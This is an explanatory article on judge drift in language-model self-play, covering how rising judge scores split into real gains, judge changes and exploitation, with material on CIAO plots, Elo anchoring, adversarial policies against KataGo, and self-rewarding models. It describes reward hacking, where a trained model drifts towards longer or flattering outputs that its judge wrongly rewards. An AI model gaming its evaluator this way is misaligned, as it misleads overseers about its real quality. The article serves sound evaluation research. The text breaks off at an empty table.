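# Judge drift in language-model self-play, and how to tell real gains from gains in the judge's eyes

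## What it means for a judge's standards to shift

In self-play, a system trains by playing against itself or copies of itself and learning from the results. This has worked well in games such as Go, where the rules determine who has won. Researchers now also apply self-play to large language models, the text-writing programs behind chatbots, but many of their tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, have no rules that determine whether the result is good. Instead, a judge scores or compares the model's outputs. The judge is usually another language model or the same model under a different instruction, and sometimes a person.

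A judge's scores can rise during training for several reasons. The model may have become better at the task. The judge, which in many systems also changes during training, may have started giving higher scores to outputs of the same quality. Or the model may have moved towards outputs that an unchanged judge wrongly accepts. All three can happen in one run, and each raises the score, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the model has improved.

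### The self-play loop

The model in training is the player (papers also call it the policy or the solver), and one training cycle is a round. In each round the player generates outputs, the judge scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the player to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) runs a small loop of this kind on school mathematics. The player writes four answers to each of 128 questions. The same model, instructed to act as judge, scores every answer without access to the correct solution, and an answer is accepted if it scores at least 0.5. A program then pairs an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on such pairs, makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The updated model starts the next round.

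The judge's verdict is the only feedback the update uses. Zhou's questions come from a dataset with known solutions, but the solutions never enter a prompt or the training signal. If the judge accepts a wrong answer and rejects a right one, the update favours the wrong answer.

Many loops add a model that writes the tasks. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) first trains such a model for 5 steps to write tasks on which the player scores badly. It then trains the player for 15 steps to score well on those tasks, and finally trains the judge for 8 steps. The judge stays fixed while the other two train, so its standards shift only between rounds.

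Self-play systems differ most in whether and how training changes the judge. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy of the starting model as judge and never updates it. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses a single model to write answers and mark them out of 5, so retraining the player also retrains the judge. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the task-writer, the player and the judge from one model and updates all three together. Its judge is rewarded only for format, with full marks if its reply contains exactly one readable score, half marks if it contains more than one, and none otherwise. This reward doesn't depend on whether the score is right, but the judge keeps changing because it shares its parameters with the other two roles.

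The case for updating the judge is that a fixed one limits how far the player can improve. Chu and colleagues argue that once the player has exhausted the distinctions the judge can make, further training yields no signal. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on language models for chemistry, takes the other side, describing an updated judge as a "moving target" for the player and a frozen one as a control variable. Both considerations are sound, but they conflict, because an update that keeps the reward informative also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare.

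### Pass rates, scores and win rates

The simplest summary of a judge's verdicts is the pass rate, the share of outputs that the judge accepts. A judge can also give each output a scalar score, which researchers then average. Yuan and colleagues use scores out of 5, while Chu and colleagues use scores between 0 and 1. In Kwan and colleagues' system, the judge writes a checklist for each task, and the score is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets.

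A win rate is the share of comparisons that one side wins when a judge picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Language-model judges can favour an output merely because of its place in the order, so Yuan and colleagues present each pair in both orders and count a tie when the two verdicts disagree. A win rate also depends on the opponent, so winning 60% against last round's player is quite different from winning 60% against the untrained starting model.

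Scores from different judges are not directly comparable. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that a second judge model graded one test, TruthfulQA, more leniently than the first, and warns that only differences under the same judge are meaningful. If a self-play run updates its judge every round, a chart of its scores compares results from different judges, so the differences between rounds are not meaningful by that standard.

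### Drift, exploitation and real gain

Judge drift is a change in the verdicts that a judge gives on the same fixed outputs. Researchers can test for it by having the judges from rounds 0 and 5 score the same saved answers. A difference larger than the judge's ordinary run-to-run variation is drift. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies the same problem in commercial products, where a supplier can replace the judge model or edit its instructions without notice. A falling score could then mean that either the product or the judge has changed. Li points out that only the judge can change the result when the items and their human labels are fixed.

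A judge can drift in how it ranks or distinguishes answers as well as in how lenient it is overall. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares the scores that older and newer versions of three judge models gave to the same pool of machine-learning research proposals. It separates three changes: all scores shift together and the ranking stays the same, some proposals trade places, or the judge stops telling proposals apart. The newer Qwen judge mainly shifted all its scores together, becoming about a third of a standard deviation more lenient. The newer Mistral judge was also more lenient on average, by 0.45 standard deviations, but it gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the selected top 30% changed. Average scores alone would not have shown this difference between the two judges. The study compared released models rather than rounds of self-play, but an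 update inside a loop can alter the same properties.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use "judge drift" differently, to mean a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human standard when the stream of cases changes. In their experiments, they cause it by changing the mix of conversations partway through a stream, without changing the judge model. Here, the term covers only a judge whose verdicts on fixed items change. The distinction matters because Kleinkop and colleagues propose to remedy drift by rewriting the judge's instructions as feedback arrives, and a rewrite that changes verdicts on old items is itself drift in the narrower sense.

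Judge exploitation is the player's movement towards outputs that an unchanged judge wrongly accepts. Papers usually call it reward hacking or overoptimisation, though *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that "reward hacking" also covers other things, such as tampering with the environment in which a program runs. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score of a fixed judge as a sum:

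judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers whatever the judge rewards other than quality, such as length or flattery. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while average true quality stays flat or falls. Judge exploitation is slightly broader because it also includes runs in which quality rises a little but bias rises faster. Kwan and colleagues saw a clear example with their frozen judge, which tended to give longer answers higher scores. Without a length penalty, the player's answers kept getting longer.

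A real gain is an improvement by the outside standard the judge is meant to stand for, such as correct solutions in mathematics or programs that work. A judge-relative gain is a rise in the judge's score that the outside standard does not confirm. The outside standard is usually unavailable during training, as Wang and colleagues note, so the loop uses a judge instead. Where correct answers exist, Zhou hides them from both player and judge and computes the judge–truth gap, which is the judge's pass rate minus the share of outputs that are correct.

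### Splitting a rise in two

Write J₀ for the judge at the start and Jₜ for the judge after t rounds, and P₀ and Pₜ for the player at the same two moments. J₀(Pₜ) is then the pass rate that the old judge gives the new player. Adding and subtracting this number splits the rise in the reported score into two terms:

Jₜ(Pₜ) − J₀(P₀) = [J₀(Pₜ) − J₀(P₀)] + [Jₜ(Pₜ) − J₀(Pₜ)]

The first bracket is the new player's gain under the old judge. The second is the change in the new player's score when the updated judge replaces the old one. The split is exact for any averaged score, but an ordinary run with an updated judge never computes J₀(Pₜ), so someone has to save the old judge and run it on the new outputs.

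The following figures are invented for illustration.

| | Old player | New player |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge's pass rate | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| New judge's pass rate | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| True accuracy | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The judge's score rose by 0.25 during training, from 0.60 to 0.85. Of this, 0.12 is the player's gain under the old judge (0.72 − 0.60) and 0.13 is the judge's change on the new player's outputs (0.85 − 0.72). Accuracy rose by only 0.03, so 0.03 of the player's 0.12 gain is real and the other 0.09 is exploitation. The gap between the judge's score and accuracy therefore widened by 0.22, from 0.10 to 0.32, with 0.09 from exploitation and 0.13 from the changed judge.

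Freezing the judge for the whole run, as in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, would therefore remove the second term but leave the mixture in the first. Any gain in the score would then show that the player had adapted to a fixed objective, but not necessarily that its outputs had improved.

The exploited part becomes visible in the judge's error rates. Zhou writes the pass rate as

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

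where the true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Suppose, again by invention, that the old judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either player. Its 0.60 for the old player then implies a false-positive rate of 0.30, since 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.60. Its 0.72 for the new player implies about 0.52. The judge is the same, but the wrong answers in front of it are different, and more of them pass. The calculation also shows that crediting the player with the full 0.03 is generous. Had the false-positive rate stayed at 0.30, the gain in accuracy would have moved the pass rate by only 0.018.

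We can also change the judge first and then the player. On the old player's outputs the judge's change is 0.10 (0.70 − 0.60), and under the new judge the player's gain is 0.15 (0.85 − 0.70). The total is still 0.25, but 0.03 has moved from the judge's share to the player's. (This equals the rise in accuracy only by coincidence.) The 0.03 is an interaction, because the judge's pass rate rose by 0.13 on the new player's outputs but by only 0.10 on the old player's. The judge therefore loosened more on the kind of output that the player had come to produce. Player and judge may have drifted together towards the same mistakes, or the judge may have become better at recognising good work of a kind that the new player produces more often. We cannot tell which from pass rates alone, and neither order of subtraction is the correct one. The safest course is to publish all four pass rates, which form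 the smallest full table of players against judges.

Chance could also easily produce an interaction of this size. If each of the four pass rates comes from 1,000 independently drawn outputs, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.028, nearly as large as the interaction of 0.03. Having both judges score the same outputs usually reduces this error.

Both terms of the split are also net figures. If a new judge accepts 50 answers its predecessor rejected and rejects 50 its predecessor accepted, those 100 changed verdicts add nothing to the second term. The changes in order that Zhang and Yang describe can also cancel out, so a comparison of two judges has to include individual items as well as averages.

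### What can be held fixed

An anchor is anything held fixed across rounds so that other changes can be measured against it. Researchers have used four main kinds.

- A frozen judge is a saved copy of a judge that re-scores the outputs of every round. It separates the player's movement from the judge's, but it cannot distinguish a real gain from exploitation of its own errors.
- A fixed comparison pool is a set of unchanged models or saved outputs that every new player meets. It shows whether the player has advanced against known opposition, but it cannot correct the errors of whatever judge decides the comparisons.
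- Hidden ground truth, such as Zhou's withheld solutions, measures real gain directly, but it exists only where answers can be checked, and on its own it cannot attribute a widening judge–truth gap to the judge or to the player.
- A human panel can assess open-ended work for which no answer key exists, but it cannot guarantee a constant standard: according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), voters on the comparison site Chatbot Arena judged unchanged models more harshly month after month for more than a year.

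## Measuring progress against fixed opponents in games and simulated evolution

Researchers used fixed comparison pools long before anyone trained language models by self-play. People who evolved competing programs, or trained programs to play board games against themselves, found that the score between two changing sides is weak evidence of whether either has improved. So they saved old opponents to play against again, and rated all players on one scale. Their problem was simpler in one respect, because the rules of a game don't change and always determine the winner correctly.

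### Why the current score says little

In competitive co-evolution, two populations of programs evolve against each other, and a program reproduces if it scores well against the current opposing population. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of these scores over time "effectively meaningless" as evidence of progress, because each generation faced different opponents. If predators and prey both get faster, the predators may catch no more than before. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

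A score can also rise without any lasting improvement. In rock-paper-scissors, if one population plays paper too often, the other gains by playing scissors more. The first population then does better by playing rock, and the second by playing paper. Each population keeps adapting successfully to its current opponents, but both keep returning to strategies they had abandoned.

Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current competitors, historical progress also includes improvement against earlier ones, and global progress extends to competitors the program has never met. They report that earlier co-evolution experiments mostly ended in cycles and showed no long-term global progress. By these definitions, a language model's win rate against the previous round's model is evidence only of local progress.

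### Plots against ancestral opponents

Cliff and Miller proposed a test for historical progress in *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), during work on simulated pursuers and evaders. They called it the "current individual versus ancestral opponent" plot, or CIAO plot. It takes three steps:

1. During the run, save the best individual of each generation in both populations, A and B.
2. After the run, play A's best individual from each generation against B's best from the same generation and from every earlier one, back to generation 0.
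3. Turn each result into a shade of grey and place it in a grid, with A's generation on one axis and the opponent's on the other.

If A has improved steadily, the shading changes smoothly, because each individual beats its opponents' ancestors and beats the oldest ones by the widest margin. Cycling produces diagonal bands, because the current individual beats recent opponents, loses to those from a few generations earlier, and beats still older ones.

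The same test works for a single lineage of players in self-play. In the invented example below, the player's strategy cycles through rock, paper and scissors twice over six rounds. Each cell gives the row player's result.

| | vs round 0 | vs round 1 | vs round 2 | vs round 3 | vs round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (paper) | win | | | | |
| Round 2 (scissors) | loss | win | | | |
| Round 3 (rock) | draw | loss | win | | |
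| Round 4 (paper) | win | draw | loss | win | |
| Round 5 (scissors) | loss | win | draw | loss | win |

Each player beats the one from the previous round, loses to the one from two rounds back and draws with the one from three rounds back. A log of win rates against the previous round would therefore show 100% five times in a row, even though the round 5 player loses to the round 0 player.

Real plots are rarely this tidy. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of 20 rock–paper–scissors players for 256 generations. With a simple genetic encoding, the populations cycled regularly, about once every 40 generations, and the plot showed clear bands after the researchers blurred it to remove small features. Irregular cycling produced a tartan-like patchwork of lines and rectangles, but random drift could produce the same pattern. Of the 22 published plots they found, 10 were tartan, 8 showed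 progress, 4 showed no progress, and none had regular bands.

A smooth gradation is good evidence of historical progress, but a tartan plot doesn't show what went wrong. Cartlidge and Bullock therefore recommend looking at the strategies too. They marked each generation in which the best player of one population strongly favoured paper, or the best player of the other strongly favoured rock. The marks formed a repeating sequence, which confirmed the cycle. In a language-model run, one could record the length, format and tone of each round's outputs.

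### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

A grid of results is hard to summarise, so researchers usually convert it into one number per player. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Rearranging gives ln[p / (1 − p)] = s_A − s_B, where p is A's chance of winning, so the difference in strength is the logarithm of A's odds. A program fits the model by choosing the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

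Elo ratings, which chess players use, put the same curve on another scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(R_A − R_B)/400)

In the Elo rating system, a 200-point lead implies a 76% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead implies odds of 10 to 1. These predictions depend only on the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player changes none of them. Ratings therefore have a fixed meaning only if someone holds certain players at set values.

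Suppose a language model beats its previous version in 55% of comparisons in each of five rounds. Each round then adds 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45), or about 35 Elo points, for a total of about 174. This lead implies that the round 5 model should beat the round 0 model about 73% of the time.

The calculation assumes that log odds add up along the chain, which is a strong form of transitivity, and that the judge's preferences stayed constant across all five comparisons. The rock–paper–scissors table completely violates the first assumption. The second fails if, for example, the judge comes to prefer bulleted lists in round 1 and plain paragraphs in round 2, and the player adapts each time. The player wins both comparisons under the judge's preferences at the time, but by round 2 it may be writing much as it did in round 0.

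Playing round 5 directly against round 0, under a single judge, tests both assumptions together and gives a more precise result. If each win rate rests on 400 independent comparisons, the 73% implied by the chain has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, while a direct match of 400 comparisons has one of about 2.2. A direct win rate below about 63% would be hard to explain by chance. Running the match under both the first and the last judge helps identify the cause of a shortfall. If round 5 wins 73% under the last judge and only 55% under the first, the change in the judge accounts for the difference. If it falls short of 73% under both, intransitive preferences are a more likely explanation, though a judge that changed back and forth could have the same effect.

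### How game programs anchored their ratings

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the rule for promoting new versions. Every 1,000 training steps, the new version played 400 games against the best version so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it took over generating the training games and became the baseline for the next comparison.

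This rule works well for choosing a training partner, but adding up the winning margins of promoted versions would overstate progress. A challenger as strong as the champion has about a 2% chance of winning more than 55% of 400 games by luck, and the rule keeps the lucky challengers and discards the unlucky ones. Any language-model pipeline that keeps only checkpoints that beat their predecessor has the same bias. Running a fresh set of comparisons after the selection removes it.

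Silver and colleagues based their ratings on separate evaluation games and tied the scale to outside opponents. They fixed four older programs (AlphaGo Fan, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo) at previously published ratings. They also included the matches that two earlier AlphaGo versions had played against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. Without these human results, they write, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". This bias may arise because versions of one program play in similar ways, so a new version can win heavily by exploiting its predecessor's particular mistakes and gain rating points that don't carry over to a human opponent.

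AlphaGo Zero finished with a rating of 5,185, ahead of AlphaGo Master at 4,858, AlphaGo Lee at 3,739 and AlphaGo Fan at 3,144. The gap between the top two implies that AlphaGo Zero should win 87% of their games, and it won 89 in a separate 100-game match with longer thinking times. (The paper prints the rating formula with e in place of the standard 10, but its statement that a 200-point gap means a 75% chance of winning fits the version with 10.) The ratings thus predicted results between closely related programs well. They are less firmly tied to human play at the top of the scale, because AlphaGo Lee, the stronger of the two programs in the human matches, is rated 1,446 points below AlphaGo Zero.

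OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, used a larger set of fixed opponents. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the developers first played 83 reference agents against one another and rated them with TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo. Zero was set as the rating of an agent that played at random, and the version that beat the world champions was rated 254. When a new agent played the reference agents, only the new agent's rating changed, so new agents could not change the scale.

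The developers also tried to avoid pairing agents more than 10 points apart, a gap at which the stronger side wins over 85% of games, because one-sided games provide little information. This saves effort, but the distance from 0 to 254 is then the sum of at least 25 smaller gaps, and the total is only as reliable as the assumption that they add up. Most of the reference agents came from OpenAI Five's own training history, so the pool contained few opponents with unfamiliar styles.

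### A weakness that the pool did not contain

The Go program KataGo shows how much testing against related programs can miss. KataGo also trains by self-play and at full strength far surpasses human professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat that copy. The adversary could feed board positions to KataGo's network and see its outputs, but during games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

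The adversary's main strategy is to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. This works less often when KataGo takes more search steps, called "visits", before each move. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans.

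A rating fitted only to the games at 4,096 visits would put the adversary about 540 Elo points above KataGo. But human amateurs beat the adversary, even though KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs. No single scale can represent this cycle. The result was more surprising because earlier work had argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues found that the defended versions could withstand the original adversary but not new ones. One new adversary, using a different attack, won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. Another, using a variant of the ring attack, won 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision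 transformer, a design from image recognition, didn't remove the weakness either.

The same researchers also ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other. They then played every adversary against every defender, which gives the same kind of grid as a CIAO plot. Given at least 16 visits, defenders typically beat all the earlier adversaries they had trained against, and adversaries beat older defenders. Both sides had therefore made progress as measured against ancestral opponents.

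Then Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary with no access to the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computation that went into training that defender. The defender had made historical progress without becoming generally safe from attack, which is the distinction Simione and Nolfi draw. The defence still had some value, since attacks on the final defender took more computation when it searched further. But the grid of past opponents could not have revealed the remaining weakness, because none of the earlier adversaries exploited it successfully.

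A pool of versions of a language model from earlier rounds has the same limit, and it also cannot correct the judge's errors. Adding unrelated models to the pool makes a shared blind spot easier to notice, and an opponent trained to exploit the player or the judge is a harder test of whichever one it targets.

### Intransitive judges and the choice of baseline

A language-model judge's preferences can form a cycle even when nobody has trained an adversary. It may prefer answer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for detail. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally compares each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged answers from 20 models, comparing each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers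 averaged the results.

Xu and colleagues checked whether a judge's preferences among three models' answers to the same instruction formed a cycle. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, this happened on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened on 21% to 23% of instructions regardless of the gap in quality. Choosing the winner of each pair by a fair coin toss would produce cycles 25% of the time, which fits the researchers' suspicion that the weaker judge could barely tell the answers apart. Both judges are several generations old, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones.

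Successive rounds of self-play usually produce models of nearly equal strength. A series of narrow wins, each over the previous round's model, therefore relies on the kind of comparison in which the stronger judge was least consistent.

After averaging over many instructions and both orders, Xu and colleagues no longer found any cycles in which GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, preferred one model overall to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The sizes of its preferences were still inconsistent. As a contestant, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley–Terry then predicts that GPT-4-Turbo should also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. The difference is about 33 Elo points, nearly as much as one round of improvement in the 55% example.

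Such discrepancies make a ranking depend on the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, producing 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models held the same place in all of them, and an average of 61% kept their place between any two rankings. This measure is strict because two neighbours that swap places both count as moved, but it shows that a small lead over one baseline is weak evidence of a general lead.

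The baseline also affects how finely a win rate can measure improvement. Near 50%, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 Elo points, while near 95% it corresponds to about 37. The untrained starting model is a useful fixed opponent early in a run, but once the player beats it almost every time, a large further gain barely changes the win rate. The previous round gives better resolution, but the opponent then changes every time and the comparison is between near-equals.

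Changing the judge's instructions helped little. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a checklist slightly reduced the number of cycles. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to the order of the answers but produced more cycles. Allowing ties also produced more cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) also reports limited gains from different prompts, and proposes cleaning the judge's training data instead. Presenting answers in both orders worked better for GPT-4-Turbo, reducing intransitivity by 17% to 44% compared with a random order.

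Xu and colleagues' main remedy is to replace the single baseline with a tournament in which every model plays every other, and to fit Bradley–Terry strengths to all the results. They compared this ranking with one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. After a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, the rank correlation rose from 95.0% with the fixed baseline to 96.4% with the tournament. Kendall's measure, which counts how many pairs of models the two rankings put in the same order, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. The improvement is modest, and the comparison used 20 released models, not successive versions of one model.

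The full tournament is practical for a short self-play run. Rounds 0 to 5 make 15 pairings, compared with 5 if each round plays only the next, and the pool can also include a few unrelated models. The researchers can then compare each observed win rate with the rate predicted by the fitted strengths. In the rock–paper–scissors table, the fitted strengths would be nearly equal and would predict close to even results, while the actual results are mostly outright wins and losses. Publishing the full table alongside the ratings lets readers see such mismatches.

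## Self-rewarding models checked by outside judges

The self-rewarding model that Yuan and colleagues built in early 2024 is the best-known system in which the player is its own judge. To measure its progress, they had an outside judge compare the model from each round with fixed opponents, read some of the answers themselves, and tested the model's grading against human rankings. Their models are several generations old, so the figures help explain how the measurements work but aren't a guide to current systems.

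### How the loop ran

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and on 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The result is the round 0 model (M1 in the paper). Each later round had four steps:

1. A separate model, which never changed, wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
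3. The same model graded each answer three times, adding up to one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. A program averaged the three grades.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. If the two scores were equal, the program discarded the pair.

The first round produced 3,964 training pairs and the second produced 6,942. Neither added new grading examples, so any change in the model's judging was a side effect of training it to answer. Chu and colleagues object that a judge risks reinforcing its own biases when it labels its own training pairs.

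### What each check held fixed

The baseline in the second row is Llama 2 70B trained only on the human-written answers.

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins / losses against the previous round | – | 55.5% / 11.7% | 47.7% / 12.5% |
| Wins / losses against the baseline | 30.5% / 30.9% | 49.2% / 14.5% | 62.5% / 9.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
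| Accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

GPT-4 judged the first two rows on 256 prompts, and the remaining comparisons were ties. In the first row, the judge stays fixed but the opponent changes every round, while in the second, both stay fixed. Both are also fixed in AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's.

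All three comparisons show improvement, but by different amounts. If a tie counts as half a win, the two round-over-round gains add up to about 291 Elo points, while the gain against the baseline is about 205. The difference is a little over twice its standard error if the comparisons are independent, which is weak evidence of the intransitivity that Xu and colleagues measured. On AlpacaEval, which uses different prompts and a much stronger opponent, the gain is about 147 points.

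The outside judging was also not entirely separate from training. Yuan and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and used Claude 2, an Anthropic model, with an AlpacaEval-style comparison prompt to decide when to stop training. If Claude 2's judgments are similar to GPT-4's, this selection favours copies that GPT-4 will rate highly.

In the human evaluation, three of the researchers compared each round's answers with the baseline's on 50 of the test prompts, without knowing which model had written which. The majority vote decided each comparison. The model's advantage grew from round to round, as it had when GPT-4 was the judge. This is the best evidence in the paper that the gain was more than a language model's preference. But a win rate near 50% on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and human readers can favour long answers too.

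The agreement with human rankings comes from an anchor set of held-out prompts from Open Assistant, a public dataset, each with two or three answers that people had ranked. The current model graded these answers, and the agreement figure is the share of pairs that it ordered as people had. The figure's rise suggests that the judge became slightly better at ranking. The figure can't detect a change in leniency, because a judge that added half a point to every answer would produce the same ranking. It also covers only answers from the dataset, whereas the judge inside the loop graded the model's own increasingly long answers. Even in round 2, only 43% of the answers that the judge gave full marks were people's first choice.

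Tests with known answers showed no general improvement. Between rounds 0 and 2, scores fell on seven of nine benchmarks, stayed level on one and rose slightly on one. Yuan and colleagues expected little gain because their training prompts had little to do with these tasks. They also point out that several of the benchmarks measure which of the given options the model assigns the highest probability, not what it writes. These results are compatible with better open-ended answers, but the evidence for improvement comes from tasks where the judge's preferences matter most.

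The round 0 judge didn't grade the round 2 answers in any of the checks, so the split described earlier can't be applied to the model's own scores.

### Longer answers under judges with similar tastes

The average answer more than doubled in length in two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the higher win rates. If the model grades longer answers higher, as Kwan and colleagues' frozen judge did, training makes its answers longer. If GPT-4, the outside judge, also prefers longer answers, the win rates rise even when the extra text adds nothing. GPT-4 stays fixed throughout, but it can't reveal errors that it shares with the model's own grading.

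*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) measured the strength of this preference by asking several models to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was concise and 64.3% when it was detailed. Claude 2.1's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 15.7% with ordinary answers to 24.4% with detailed ones, a gain of about 96 Elo points. That gain, from one added instruction, is nearly two-thirds as large as the AlpacaEval gain from two rounds of self-rewarding training. The models and the amounts of extra text differ, so this doesn't tell us what share of the self-rewarding gain came from length, but the raw win rate can't rule out a large share.

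### Estimating the win rate at equal length

Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates what the win rate would be if both sides wrote answers of the same length. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

log odds of a win = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term represents the general difference in quality between the two models. The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions are harder for the baseline than others. The length term is

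φ × tanh(length difference ÷ standard deviation of the length differences)

where φ measures how much the judge's preference depends on length in that model's comparisons. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length has less effect. To obtain the length-controlled win rate, a program fits all three terms, sets the length term to zero, and averages the predicted probabilities of a win over the 805 instructions.

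In an invented example, the model and instruction terms add up to −1.5, φ is 0.6, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.6 × tanh(1), or about 0.46, which raises the predicted chance of winning from 18% to 26%.

The method estimates instruction difficulty once, from all the models on the leaderboard, then fits each model separately. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the older scores, so the method is suitable for comparing rounds.

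In the tests with different instructions, length control narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, it raised the win rates' rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But an older version of GPT-4 still had win rates ranging from 21.6% to 33.8%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one small model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% when the researchers changed only its target length.

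The estimate also depends on the curve assumed in the regression, especially when nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, because few comparisons then show what happens at equal length. Some longer answers are better because they contain more useful information, and the correction can remove part of that benefit. It also does not correct for the judge's other preferences, such as a preference for lists or a confident tone.

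Yuan and colleagues published before length-controlled win rates existed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, later ran the self-rewarding method for four rounds on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the outside judge. The raw AlpacaEval win rate rose from 6.0% to 19.7%, and the length-controlled rate from 8.7% to 19.9%. Length control reduces the gain from about 235 Elo points to about 166, so roughly 70% of it remains.

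Accuracy on GSM8K rose in this run from 53.0% to 55.0%, and the model solved about three more of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test. These gains are small, but they did not turn into losses as in the 2024 run. The length results may not apply to the 2024 run either, because answer lengths changed differently in the two runs. Answers in the newer run grew from 1,324 to 1,882 characters and stayed shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's average of 2,049, while the 2024 run's answers grew from about half that average to well above it. The newer experiment also trained and tested new models and did not re-score the 2024 answers with a new judge.

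### Training the judge as well

Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* that the self-rewarding method stalls because nothing in it directly trains the judging. They gave the model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on grading examples to get a round 0 model, then ran four rounds of training with the new method.

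In each round, the player wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the judge graded every answer 11 times. In the first two rounds, a program also selected the answer for each prompt whose grades varied most. The meta-judge compared the judgements of that answer in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and the program converted the results into Elo ratings. DPO then trained the model to write judgements like the highest-rated one, alongside the usual training on answers.

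Wu and colleagues also controlled length when choosing the training pairs. The preferred answer was the shortest of those with scores close to the best, and the rejected answer was the longest of those with scores close to the worst. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how close the scores must be. With a best score of 4.8, a worst score of 3.8 and a setting of 0.4, the preferred answer is the shortest one scoring at least 4.4, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring at most 4.2. The setting rose from 0 in round 1 to 0.32 in rounds 2 and 3 and 0.4 in round 4. Without length control in round 4, answers would have averaged 2,212 characters instead of 2,003, so the judge's scores still favored longer answers.

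| | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
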